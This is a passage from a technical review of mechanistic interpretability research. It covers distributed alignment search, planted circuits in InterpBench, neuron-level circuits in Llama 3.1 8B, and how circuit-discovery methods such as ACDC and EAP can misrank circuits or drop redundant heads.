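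The direction in the residual stream passes the same test. No subspace of the residual stream is invisible to every later head, so Makelov and colleagues treated the part that the three name movers cannot read as disconnected. They also computed, without DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity to the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They regard the residual stream as a safer place to search because everything that earlier layers contribute at that token position has to pass through it, but can bypass an MLP.

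Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who invented DAS, disagreed with this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They mainly argue that the test for disconnected parts also rejects good directions. Their example is h₃ in the copying network, which is obviously the correct unit but would be an illusion by this standard. Removing its disconnected part changes the direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the swap from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5.

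The calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which makes the swap give 5 again. But the combined direction then gives 5 too, because a network with a single output has only one direction left once the disconnected ones are removed, and both candidates reduce to it. Without rescaling, h₃ gives 1.8 and the combined direction gives 2.6. Neither version of the test can distinguish h₃ from the combined direction in the copying network.

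Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in that network, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions. In a transformer, they add, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses it. The dispute is therefore about whether the boundaries between components are real. Wu and colleagues treat the unexpected directions as facts about how the network represents information. But if the question is which site carries a variable in ordinary runs, the evidence is strong that it isn't the MLP layer, because replacing all of that layer's activations with those from the source run changes nothing.

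Wu and colleagues also argue that flipping 4.2% of answers would never have counted as a discovery, and that the margin-based measure can come arbitrarily close to 100% without changing a single answer. Makelov and colleagues had already responded that a circuit often has several parts, and that three parts that each remove half the margin would together flip the answer. In their second experiment, on factual recall, the swaps did change the model's answers. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it needed to learn only "give the source's answer". This objection is fair, and it shows why tests on new inputs, like those in the Alpaca study, matter.

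### One direction, several heads

The most useful evidence in the reply for the choice between heads and directions comes from another experiment on the IOI task. Wu and colleagues trained a single DAS direction for name position at different sites in layer 8, counting from zero. Answers flipped as follows:

| Site in layer 8 | IIA |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | about 11% |
| Output of the whole attention block | about 48% |
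| Residual stream leaving the layer | about 69% |
| Any single attention head | 0% |

Heads 6 and 10 are the two S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had found in this layer, and leaving them out lowered the IIA the most. But a direction that spanned only these two heads had an IIA below 20%, and Wu and colleagues had to include all the heads to reach the full value. In layer 9, where the model retrieves the right name, they needed up to 11 of the 12 heads, even though that layer's head 9 is the strongest name mover.

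No single head in layer 8 carries enough of the variable to flip the answer, but one direction in the residual stream after the layer does in about seven cases out of ten. A head with an IIA of 0% may still contribute, because IIA counts flipped answers, so a head that removes 30% of the margin scores the same as one that removes none. The variable is split across the heads that write it but localized in the residual stream.

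The same variable can therefore look distributed when someone searches for heads and localized when they search for a direction in the stream, even on the same prompts. Some of the signal also entered the stream before layer 8, so it builds up over at least two layers.

### How much the map may do

DAS assumes that V lies in a linear subspace. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and some variables may have a curved or otherwise nonlinear encoding. A more flexible map would find those too. Sutter and colleagues prove that without any limit on the map, a search succeeds whatever the network does. Under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is a valid abstraction of every network that solves it:

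- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The order of steps in the algorithm fits the order of layers in the network.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the swap can produce the algorithm's answer even if the network never computed V, because the map can compute V instead. Each hidden state identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input, compute V and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map only needs to return some hidden state from which the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

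The experiments show that gradient descent can find maps of this kind. Sutter and colleagues used an invertible neural network as the map and applied it to the IOI task in Pythia models, with the order of the names as the hypothesized variable. An eight-layer map reached near-perfect IIA at every stage of the 410-million-parameter model's training, including before training began. It also reached perfect IIA on randomly initialized models of every size, including two sizes that never learn the task. Linear maps reached near-perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose with the model's accuracy.

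The equality puzzle gave a similar result. Linear maps worked in the first layer and failed in the third, which suggests the variables have a location. With nonlinear maps, the difference between the layers disappeared. The most flexible map exceeded 80% even on an untrained network.

When researchers say they have found a variable, then, they mean they found it using a certain kind of map. Restricting the map to be linear makes the claim informative, because linear maps distinguish trained networks from random ones, but the restriction is itself an assumption about how networks encode information. The theorem proves that a map exists, but doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. In the puzzle, even nonlinear maps stayed near 50% for the algorithm that stores the first object, and Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being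 too small.

Linear maps can also join causally unrelated features into an imitation of the hypothesized variable, and *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which they do. In one test, a more flexible kind of linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided the task is hard enough to expose an imitation.

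*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tries to rule out such imitations with controls. It uses only linear subspaces and reports each result as the margin over a random subspace. It also tests whether two subspaces have separate effects and whether a subspace learned on one type of prompt works on another. A map fitted only to its training swaps should fail both tests. These checks make a direction much more credible, but researchers have to run them for each variable, and a high IIA alone is not enough.

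### Neurons inside the MLP

Neurons avoid part of this problem because the architecture fixes their coordinates, so nobody has to learn a map. But researchers gave up on them early because single neurons respond to unrelated things, and turned to learned features such as those of sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place.

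Earlier work took its neuron baseline from the MLP's output, after the layer's second matrix has mixed the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix, which form a privileged basis. On Llama 3.1 8B this made circuits about 100 times smaller for the same quality, although the layer's computation was the same in both cases.

They tested this on subject-verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They scored each neuron on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in the subject's number, kept the highest-scoring neurons and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. They measured faithfulness by the margin between the two verbs. They also measured *completeness*, which here is 0 if removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every neuron. Wang and colleagues use the term for a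 different criterion.

The size of a neuron circuit also depends on how the neurons are scored. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Relevance patching, which replaces the nonlinear steps with linear ones when it computes gradients, removed this difference. About 200 neurons then gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is about 0.04% of the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 in each of its 32 layers.

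Arora and colleagues' completeness result is stronger evidence than Chen and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues trained their search to find sheaves whose remainder failed at the task. Arora and colleagues only ranked neurons by score, and the model still lost the behaviour when they removed the top 200. This makes it unlikely that a second set of MLP neurons could do the same job.

Still, the task is narrow. All the sentences follow four templates, with 40 test pairs for each, and the model only has to choose between two forms of a verb. Arora and colleagues got similar results when they scored neurons without the contrasting sentences, but they still used the same templates. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. When they pruned the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to preserve 80% of the margin. And since the nodes in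 these circuits are MLP neurons, the attention heads work as usual, so the test doesn't show how computation is divided among heads.

Arora and colleagues also traced a chain of reasoning. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the instruction-tuned version of the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer. They picked 23 of these by hand because their automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and weakening the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

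The hand-picking limits what one can conclude, because neurons chosen for their clear descriptions are bound to form groups with clear labels. Of the 257 neurons, 234 remain unlabelled, and Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons from the circuits by hand. The interventions are better evidence than the labels, since choosing neurons this way doesn't guarantee that suppressing "Texas" will yield another state's capital.

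### Few neurons, many layers

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues looked for groups of neurons without using hand-picked tasks. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly web pages, encyclopedia articles and mathematical text. For each prompt, they multiplied every neuron's activation by the gradient of the model's prediction and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that scored highly on the same prompts more often than expected by chance, and divided the resulting graph into groups they call communities.

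They tested the communities on another ten million prompts. A community explains a set of layers on a prompt if removing it clearly changes the prediction, while removing only the other MLP neurons in those layers largely preserves it. Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers must also change the prediction, because otherwise the layers would not matter. In all these tests the attention heads kept running, as did 17 neurons that scored among the highest on more than 20% of prompts.

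One community, made up of six neurons in six different layers between 2 and 14, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing the six changed the distribution over next words by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, these six and four of the 17 frequently important ones, gave a divergence of only 0.053.

The six neurons partly replace one another. The strongest, in layer 14, recovers most of the behaviour by itself, but removing any one of the six alone hardly changes the prediction. Removing the neurons in layers 14 and 5 together raises the average divergence from 0.06 to 0.65, and removing a third, in layer 12, raises it to 2.20. So a behaviour can depend on very few neurons and still be distributed, in this case through partly redundant copies. Not every community works this way. In one that copies names from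 earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Communities of at most 128 neurons explained at least one layer on 10.3% of the test prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They explained at least 12 layers on 3.3% of prompts, so on most explained prompts the community accounts for only part of the computation. Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last token of each prompt, which misses mechanisms that work across positions, and they note that their method may have overlooked communities. The other 90% of prompts could involve computations that need many neurons, or computations that the method failed to find. Most of the communities handle common phrases or suppress particular words. Only 3.7% perform retrieval or computation, the category closest to the algorithms that researchers plant.

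A small number of neurons says how *sparse* a computation is. Whether the computation is *confined* to one component is a separate question, and the examples differ on it:

| Variable or behaviour | What carries it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Addition in Llama 3.1 8B | 28 neurons | MLP layer 18 |
| A vowel after "an" in Llama 3.1 8B | 6 neurons | 6 MLP layers |
| Dallas, Texas, Austin in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23 labelled neurons out of 257 | 15 MLP layers for the 23 |
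| Name position in GPT-2 small | 1 direction | Residual stream after layer 8, with several heads writing to it |

The addition result comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which used DAS to find subspaces for arithmetic and then identified the neurons whose output weights align with them. Llama uses these neurons for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. This is the best example so far of a computation that is both sparse and confined. The boundary may still not be sharp, since the addition community that Shilov and colleagues found has eight neurons in layers 18 and 19.

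Planting addition in one MLP layer would produce something fairly close to what Llama learned by itself, but planting the rule for "an" in one layer would not. IIT training requires that swapping the chosen layer change the answer, while removing any one of the six neurons in Llama makes almost no difference, so training would have to concentrate the rule in one place.

In GPT-2 small, many heads together write the name-position signal. Strict IIT would push one head to write all of it and the others to stop contributing. Supervising a direction in the residual stream would let several heads write the signal together, and is in line with Gupta and colleagues' suggestion to plant variables in subspaces.

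## Does the training create a localization that ordinary training does not?

Supervising a direction in the residual stream restricts a network much less than supervising a head. A linear network can rotate its hidden activations and undo the rotation in the next matrix, so a researcher can choose a rotation that puts a given variable in the first coordinate. For example, a network that stores V and N separately can compute the same function as one that stores the mixtures (V + N)/√2 and (V − N)/√2. A network trained to keep V in the first coordinate can therefore still compute every function that it could compute with V mixed across both neurons.

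Only the choice of coordinates is free in this way. V must already lie along some direction of the hidden activations, and a rotation can't undo superposition. In a transformer, the rotation must also be the same at every layer, because the residual stream carries its contents forward unchanged. So a rotation can't put one variable in the first coordinate after layer 3 and an unrelated one in the same coordinate after layer 8.

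### Normalization and the optimizer

Transformers normalize the residual stream before each component reads it, which complicates the argument. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, which rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm, used in GPT-2, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others. For example, subtracting the average from (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), but if the vector is first rotated by 45° to (1.41, 0), subtracting the average leaves (0.71, −0.71).

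Both methods usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that when these gains are distinct, the only rotations that preserve an RMSNorm model's output are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. But one can fold the gains and the subtraction of the average into the neighbouring weight matrices, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Any rotation then preserves the output, provided that it applies to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.

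Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the argument on a model with 200 million parameters. They gave it a normalization without preferred coordinates and rotated all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and it changed by less than it does between random seeds. They also trained a model with a different fixed random rotation at every point where a component reads or writes, and it performed as well as an ordinary one. Transformers evidently don't need particular residual-stream coordinates to learn.

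The rotation argument covers only which functions the weights can express, not which weights training will find. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so its path depends on the coordinates. In the model that Elhage and colleagues started from, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values, whereas a network with no preferred coordinates should spread large features over all of them. They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding errors, and suspected Adam. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* later reproduced the extreme coordinates in a model with 12 million parameters and found that they disappear when plain gradient descent replaces Adam.

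The choice of coordinates can change what a network learns even when it doesn't change the function the network computes. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. An attention head scores a pair of positions by x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, so rotating both W_Q and W_K leaves every score unchanged. The two networks in each pair initially differed only by such rotations and saw the same data in the same order. Under plain gradient descent, they remained equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam, which SIIT also uses, they diverged at the first step, and their products W_Qᵀ W_K ended up 56% apart. Planting a variable in one set of coordinates instead of another could therefore produce a different network, even if both networks are equally good.

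### Which head and which neuron

InterpBench plants its variables in whole heads and MLP layers. Singh's rotations show that coordinates within a head are interchangeable, but no rotation moves a computation from one head to another, because each head has its own attention pattern.

Suppose two positions hold the numbers x₁ and x₂, and the network must compute x₁ − x₂. Two heads can do this if one copies x₁ and the other copies x₂ with the sign reversed. A single head with fixed attention weights can't, because it applies the same matrix at both positions and its attention weights are never negative. If both numbers are 0 or 1, a single head can instead contribute +1 from the first position and −1 from the second, and attend to whichever position holds a 1. This gives the right difference, but by a different algorithm from that of the two heads.

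The restriction is stronger for single MLP neurons. A common type of neuron (ReLU) takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs zero if the result is negative. Two such neurons can detect whether two true/false inputs differ:

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The XOR of two binary inputs is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. One neuron can't compute it, because its weighted input plus bias would have to be positive for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not for (0, 0), and any such sum is also positive for (1, 1). Requiring the variable to sit in one neuron therefore rules out a solution that uses two neurons, but requiring it to sit in the MLP layer does not, because the layer's output matrix adds the two neurons together.

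InterpBench's choice of heads therefore constrains the network, and its choice of MLP layers does so more mildly. A solution with one head per step exists, at least for heads of the compiled size, since the compiled program is an example. Gupta and colleagues gave each head half the internal dimension of a compiled head, so the trained network may have to pack its variables more tightly. The constraint may explain why SIIT training failed on most of the further programs that Tan and colleagues tried, or the tasks may have been hard to learn. Training the same architectures without the constraint would separate the two explanations.

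### Zeroing the spare components

In the trained SIIT models, swapping activations and averaging them both cleanly separate the planted nodes from the others. Gupta and colleagues also replaced each activation with zero, and in some models the separation failed. Zeroing any node outside the circuit had no effect in 8 of the 16 main models. In six others, the largest effect was between 0.01 and 0.11. In the remaining two, which output a number instead of a label, the largest effects were 0.43 and 1.00.

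The table gives the range of node effects (the share of answers that are wrong after the intervention) for these two models and a spam-detection model.

| Task | Nodes | Swapped | Averaged | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of opening tokens minus share of closing tokens | Planted | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.61 to 0.76 | 0.82 to 0.98 |
| | Outside | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Fraction of "x" so far (frac_prevs) | Planted | 1.00 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.97 |
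| | Outside | 0.00 to 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Spam detection | Planted | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| | Outside | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.10 |

For the first task, the effects of zeroing nodes outside the circuit have quartiles of 0.17, 0.75 and 0.96, so half of these supposedly idle nodes each spoil at least three quarters of the answers when zeroed. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation may be unreliable, as is widely believed.

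One good reason to distrust zeroing is that zero is an arbitrary value for a component, which is why Li and Subramani repeated their zeroing experiments with averages as a check. Zeroing also removes constant outputs, which the strictness loss permits. If a spare node always adds 10, swapping its output between inputs changes nothing, but zeroing it makes every answer wrong by 10. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that averaging and swapping remove only what varies across inputs.

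Constants would also explain why the numerical tasks stand out. A shift of 0.06 makes a numerical answer count as wrong, but a predicted label changes only if the shift changes which logit is highest.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component with whichever constant does the least damage. Any extra damage from another method comes from the misleading value that method inserts, not from the loss of information. In the model for opening and closing tokens, replacing any one outside node with its average does no harm beyond the tolerance of 0.05, so each node alone contributes only a constant, within that tolerance. The large effects come from replacing nodes with zero.

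Together, the outside nodes contribute more. Averaging all of them at once left only 53% of that model's answers correct, and none of the frac_prevs model's, whereas it would have changed nothing if every outside node were exactly constant. Variations that are too small to matter individually can add up. Ten nodes that each shift the answer by 0.03 in the same direction would each pass the test, but together they would move the answer by 0.3. Training swapped only one outside node at a time, so it put little pressure on the model to remove such small contributions. Part of the damage may also come from the unfamiliar combination of activations, as Gupta and colleagues suggest. Still, for the numerical tasks, the explanation that the circuits are not entirely true is at least partly right.

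Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside nodes that matter under zeroing have small activations that vary little. Their example is a head in the last layer of the frac_prevs model, with an effect of 0.42 and an average activation norm of 1.51 ± 0.55. They contrast it with an MLP layer whose role they don't understand, in a model that counts words by length, with an effect of 0.11 and a normalized norm of 1.33 ± 0.55. These figures hardly support a contrast, and a spread of about a third of the average is not obviously small.

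The spam model has the opposite problem. Swapping a planted node always changes its answer, yet zeroing one leaves every answer correct. The rest of the network must be able to find the answer without the planted node, perhaps through the direct path from the token embeddings to the output, which none of the training losses swaps. This is how a backup would behave if the planted node normally outweighed it. Averaging the planted node leaves a constant contribution to the output, which is wrong for 22% of inputs, while zeroing removes that contribution, so the backup determines the answer. If the figure is right, SIIT trained the planted node to carry the answer but left the rest of the network able to find it too.

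All these tests use inputs from the training task, and spare components need to be constant only on those inputs. For example, in a network trained on numbers up to 100, a spare node that outputs 10 + max(0, x − 100) is constant on every training input but takes part in the computation when x exceeds 100.

### Effects in GPT-2 small

The separation is less clean in GPT-2 small, a natural model, where Gupta and colleagues measured overlapping effects for nodes inside and outside the published IOI circuit. The middle half of the circuit's nodes had effects between 0.008 and 0.024, and the middle half of the other nodes had effects between 0.007 and 0.008. They take the low values inside the circuit as a sign that the computation may be more spread out or more redundant than in their planted models.

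The values outside the circuit may not reflect any influence. The node effect counts every wrong answer after a swap, including answers that the model would have got wrong anyway. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 98.9% to 99.8% on IOI for GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture. Errors that a model makes without any swap could therefore produce a node effect of up to about 0.01, which would account for the values of nearly all the nodes outside the circuit.

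The same background also makes the circuit look weaker. About a quarter of its nodes score no more than 0.008, so swapping any one of them alone changes almost no answers. In most of the main planted models, every planted node has an effect of 1.00. Effects this large are typical of SIIT training but not of the best-studied natural circuit. Part of the difference must come from size, since GPT-2 small has 144 heads and many redundant routes, while each planted model has a handful of heads and performs one task.

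### Comparing supervised and natural twins

Gupta and colleagues trained natural twins with the same architecture and task as the IIT and SIIT models, which removes the difference in size. Under ACDC, the natural twins behaved slightly more like the IIT models than like the SIIT models. But the SIIT models correlated about as strongly with the natural twins (0.80) as with the IIT models (0.79). Natural networks also differ from one another, so a second natural network trained from a different random seed would have provided a baseline for these correlations.

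He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s so far in a binary sequence is odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. For every possible set of hidden units, they then copied those units' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the answer followed the first input. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

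They repeated the test on IOI, using all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of five models that differed only in their random seed needed two. The published circuit has 26 heads. These numbers are much smaller because swapping a late head also carries over what earlier heads computed for it. The number of heads needed also depends on the threshold. At 95%, some of the five models needed three, and one went from two to three and back during the second half of its training.

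None of these 36 natural networks kept its variable in a single unit or head, so planting the variable in one site would have required a solution that ordinary training didn't find in any of them. But none needed more than four sites, so the variable was still localized to a few places, and the planted arrangement differs from these natural ones in degree.

In their original experiments, Geiger and colleagues compared networks trained with IIT to counterparts trained without it. In the vision task, ordinary training produced most of the localization that IIT did on the training data, but little of it on digits in unfamiliar positions. These comparisons test the ordinary network only at the site chosen for the IIT network, so a low score could mean that the ordinary network spreads the variable out or that it localizes the variable elsewhere.

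The best evidence on a language model comes from Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, who trained existing models to confine one behaviour to fewer connections. Each round has three steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections by EAP-IG and cut up to 30% of them, starting with the weakest.
2. Train a small set of additional weights until the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output probabilities.
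3. Undo the round if accuracy on the task falls by more than 5 percentage points or if perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises by more than 5% on other text.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, this left 24 heads, compared with 61 for a search at the same accuracy without any training. Senthil Kumar then swapped the variable that the S-inhibition heads carry. The answer changed as the published algorithm predicts in 93.0% of pairs in the trained circuit, 73.5% in the untrained circuit of 61 heads and 64.5% in the unmodified model. The training rewarded the model only for doing without the other connections, not for responding to such swaps, which is closer to the strictness loss than to the IIT loss. Suppressing those connections was enough to make the model's answer follow the swapped variable more reliably.

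The training strengthened a localization that already existed. In the median run, an untrained circuit chosen by the same rule contained all the connections of the trained one. Changing the weights still made the circuits smaller, since the same search with fixed weights gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 combinations of task and model, by a factor of 7.4 on average. The other behaviours that Senthil Kumar tested in the same models became no easier to localize. The training failed on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the trained circuit kept 453 connections, compared with 240 for the standard search.

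Training that plants a circuit does create localization that ordinary training does not, mainly by concentrating in one head what natural networks divide among several. The effect is strongest on the training inputs and under the swaps used in training. In the networks where researchers have measured where the variable is stored, natural training had already confined much of it to a few sites, so supervision mostly strengthened localization that was already there. That may not be true of the InterpBench tasks, because Gupta and colleagues compared the natural twins' weights and their behaviour under search but did not measure where those networks store each variable.

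## Do methods proven on planted circuits find localized structure everywhere?

Ordinary training often confines a variable to a few sites, so a method that reports a small circuit in a language model may well be right. The concern is that it would report a small circuit in any network. Such a bias could arise in four ways:

1. The benchmark has a single answer key. InterpBench compares a method's ranking of edges with one list, so a different circuit that works just as well loses points.
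2. The search itself prefers small circuits. ACDC, subnetwork probing and EAP all drop edges that seem unimportant, whatever the network is like, and they did so before InterpBench existed.
3. Researchers choose settings on planted circuits. A threshold or type of ablation that suits a confined circuit may not suit a distributed one.
4. The benchmark contains no distributed computation. A method never loses points for missing one. The circuits that people had worked out by hand didn't fill this gap, since nobody knew the complete answer for those networks.

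### Different circuits that work equally well

Geng and colleagues ran EAP-IG 30 times on each of ten planted models, each time having it return a circuit the same size as the planted one. The 30 runs produced 30 different circuits on nine models and 25 on the tenth, so at most one circuit per model can match the planted circuit exactly. Yet on all ten models, the circuits EAP-IG found reproduced the full model's answers at least as often, on average, as the planted circuit did, and on seven models their average was 100%.

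The differences may be minor. This experiment's answer key lists every outgoing edge of every planted node, and many of those edges may carry nothing that later components use. But a score that compares edges counts every difference. This does little harm within a planted model, where training suppressed the alternatives. It matters more if researchers use such scores to choose a method for a network with real backups, because methods that return only one route score higher.

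Different edge lists can also make one mechanism look like several. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied how five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a sequence of tokens. It extracted 75 circuits, using common tokens for some and rarer tokens for others. The circuits had different edges, but edges found only for one frequency band mostly worked for the others too. In the four larger models, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also worked, which is better evidence of a common mechanism than shared edges are. Repeated searches within one band also returned different circuits, which suggests that each search picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs.

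Comparisons between circuits also depend on rules that papers often leave unstated, as Sheng and Fu (2026) show in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers with 1,024 attention heads to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and asked whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero share a circuit. For each model, they took the ten heads with the most connections running through them. The number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either set was 0.666.

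However, many heads had the same count, and the procedure had broken ties by list order, which favours the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. They also compared groups of connections, sorted by layer and component type, and got an overlap of 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random groups. A third analysis scored individual weights, which produced no ties, and the overlap between the top ten heads was about 0.006, close to chance. The finding that two models use the same few heads therefore came from the tie-breaking rule.

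Sheng and Fu's interventions gave clearer results. Some proofs combine two simpler rules, and their circuits contain nodes that the circuits for the simpler rules lack. Removing those nodes from the sparse model cut accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. Sheng and Fu recommend that papers report the extraction rule, the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline along with any overlap.

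### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Scoring circuits by their behavior doesn't require knowing the correct circuit in advance. Geng and colleagues used a faithfulness score that measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. But when they compared circuits of equal size, the one with the better faithfulness score sometimes gave the model's answer less often. They call such a pair *misranked*.

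The comparison included circuits that four search methods had found and candidates made without any search, by swapping some components of a known circuit for an equal number from outside it. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked two candidates when the replacement activations came from other prompts.

| Candidates | Ten planted models | Four tasks in natural models |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copies of a known circuit | 0.7% to 16.3%, by task | 4.4% to 7.8%, by task |
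| Found by EAP | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 2.5% | 24.4% |
| Found by ACDC | 8.4% | 20.6% |
| Found by edgewise subnetwork probing | 16.2% | 13.2% |

For EAP-IG, checking faithfulness only on planted models would have led a researcher to expect about a tenth of the errors that occur on natural models. Ties explain part of the gap, because EAP-IG's circuits often score 100% on the planted models, and two circuits that both score 100% can't be misranked.

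Most of the errors on natural models were small. Among circuits found by search methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave the model's answer 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points less often on average. Other kinds of ablation led to much larger errors. In one planted model, an edited copy had a better faithfulness score than the planted circuit in 71.7% of comparisons under zero ablation, and those copies gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often. Because the errors depend on the ablation, *CircuitKIT* reports several checks for each circuit instead of a single faithfulness score.

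Geng and colleagues attribute faithfulness's misranking of circuits to *context distortion*. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so faithfulness partly measures how well the circuit works on unfamiliar inputs. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored the original activations on some of the connections outside both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of connections that, when restored, gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the possible groups of connections was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

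This shows that the ranking depends on the context, but the search had up to 50 attempts per pair. There was no matching test on correctly ranked pairs, so restoring some activations might overturn correct rankings just as easily. Geng and colleagues also point out that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism, so their "better" circuit is better only at matching those answers.

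Because the circuits in each pair are equally large, the study can't show that faithfulness scores favor localized circuits, but it does suggest how they could. A subgraph that depends little on the rest of the network will lose the least performance when the rest is replaced. If a computation involves many components, any small circuit must omit some of them, so a self-contained shortcut could score higher than a fragment of the real computation. The three-edge sheaf for indirect object identification (IOI), which probably just suppresses the more frequent name, may be an example.

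### Why searches drop the second copy

The preference for small circuits has a more direct effect on redundant copies. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a one-layer network by hand in which two heads each write a constant to the same place. The network then applies a nonlinear function m to their sum x. Depending on m, the network needs both heads, needs only one of them, or adds their contributions.

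| Gate | m(x) | Output with both heads | With one head zeroed | With both zeroed | Found by ACDC and Edge Pruning | Found by EAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both heads | Both heads |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | One head | Neither head |
| Adder | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1.5 or 1 | 0 | Both heads | Both heads |

In the OR network, ACDC deletes whichever head it tests first and keeps the other. Edge Pruning could keep both, but keeping the second head increases its sparsity penalty with no benefit. EAP multiplies each head's output by the slope of m at x = 2, where m is flat, so it estimates zero effect for both heads.

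ACDC and Edge Pruning thus attribute the computation to one head in a network that has two copies of it. The circuit they find is small and perfectly faithful, and nobody tuned the methods on planted circuits to get this result. InterpBench couldn't have revealed the error, because SIIT trains the spare components to have no effect.

As with Heimersheim and Nanda's logic gates, the results reverse when patching runs in the other direction. When Chen, Yang and colleagues started with both heads zeroed and restored them one at a time, all three methods identified the full OR gate but not the full AND gate. To address this, they propose adding up the effects of removing and restoring each edge.

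On three tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI, removing the circuits found by this combined search damaged the model more than removing ordinary circuits with the same number of edges. For ACDC and Edge Pruning, the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so a researcher comparing faithfulness scores would have no reason to prefer the more complete one. In the IOI circuit that ACDC found, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several S-inhibition heads that feed one backup name mover, as one would expect of real backups.

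The combined search also made results more stable. Chen, Yang and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges that differed between pairs of circuits. For Edge Pruning circuits with 1,000 edges on IOI, the combined search reduced the difference by about 90 edges. Redundancy may therefore cause some of the variation between runs that Chen and colleagues found with their low-overlap sheaves.

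### How MIB measures circuit size

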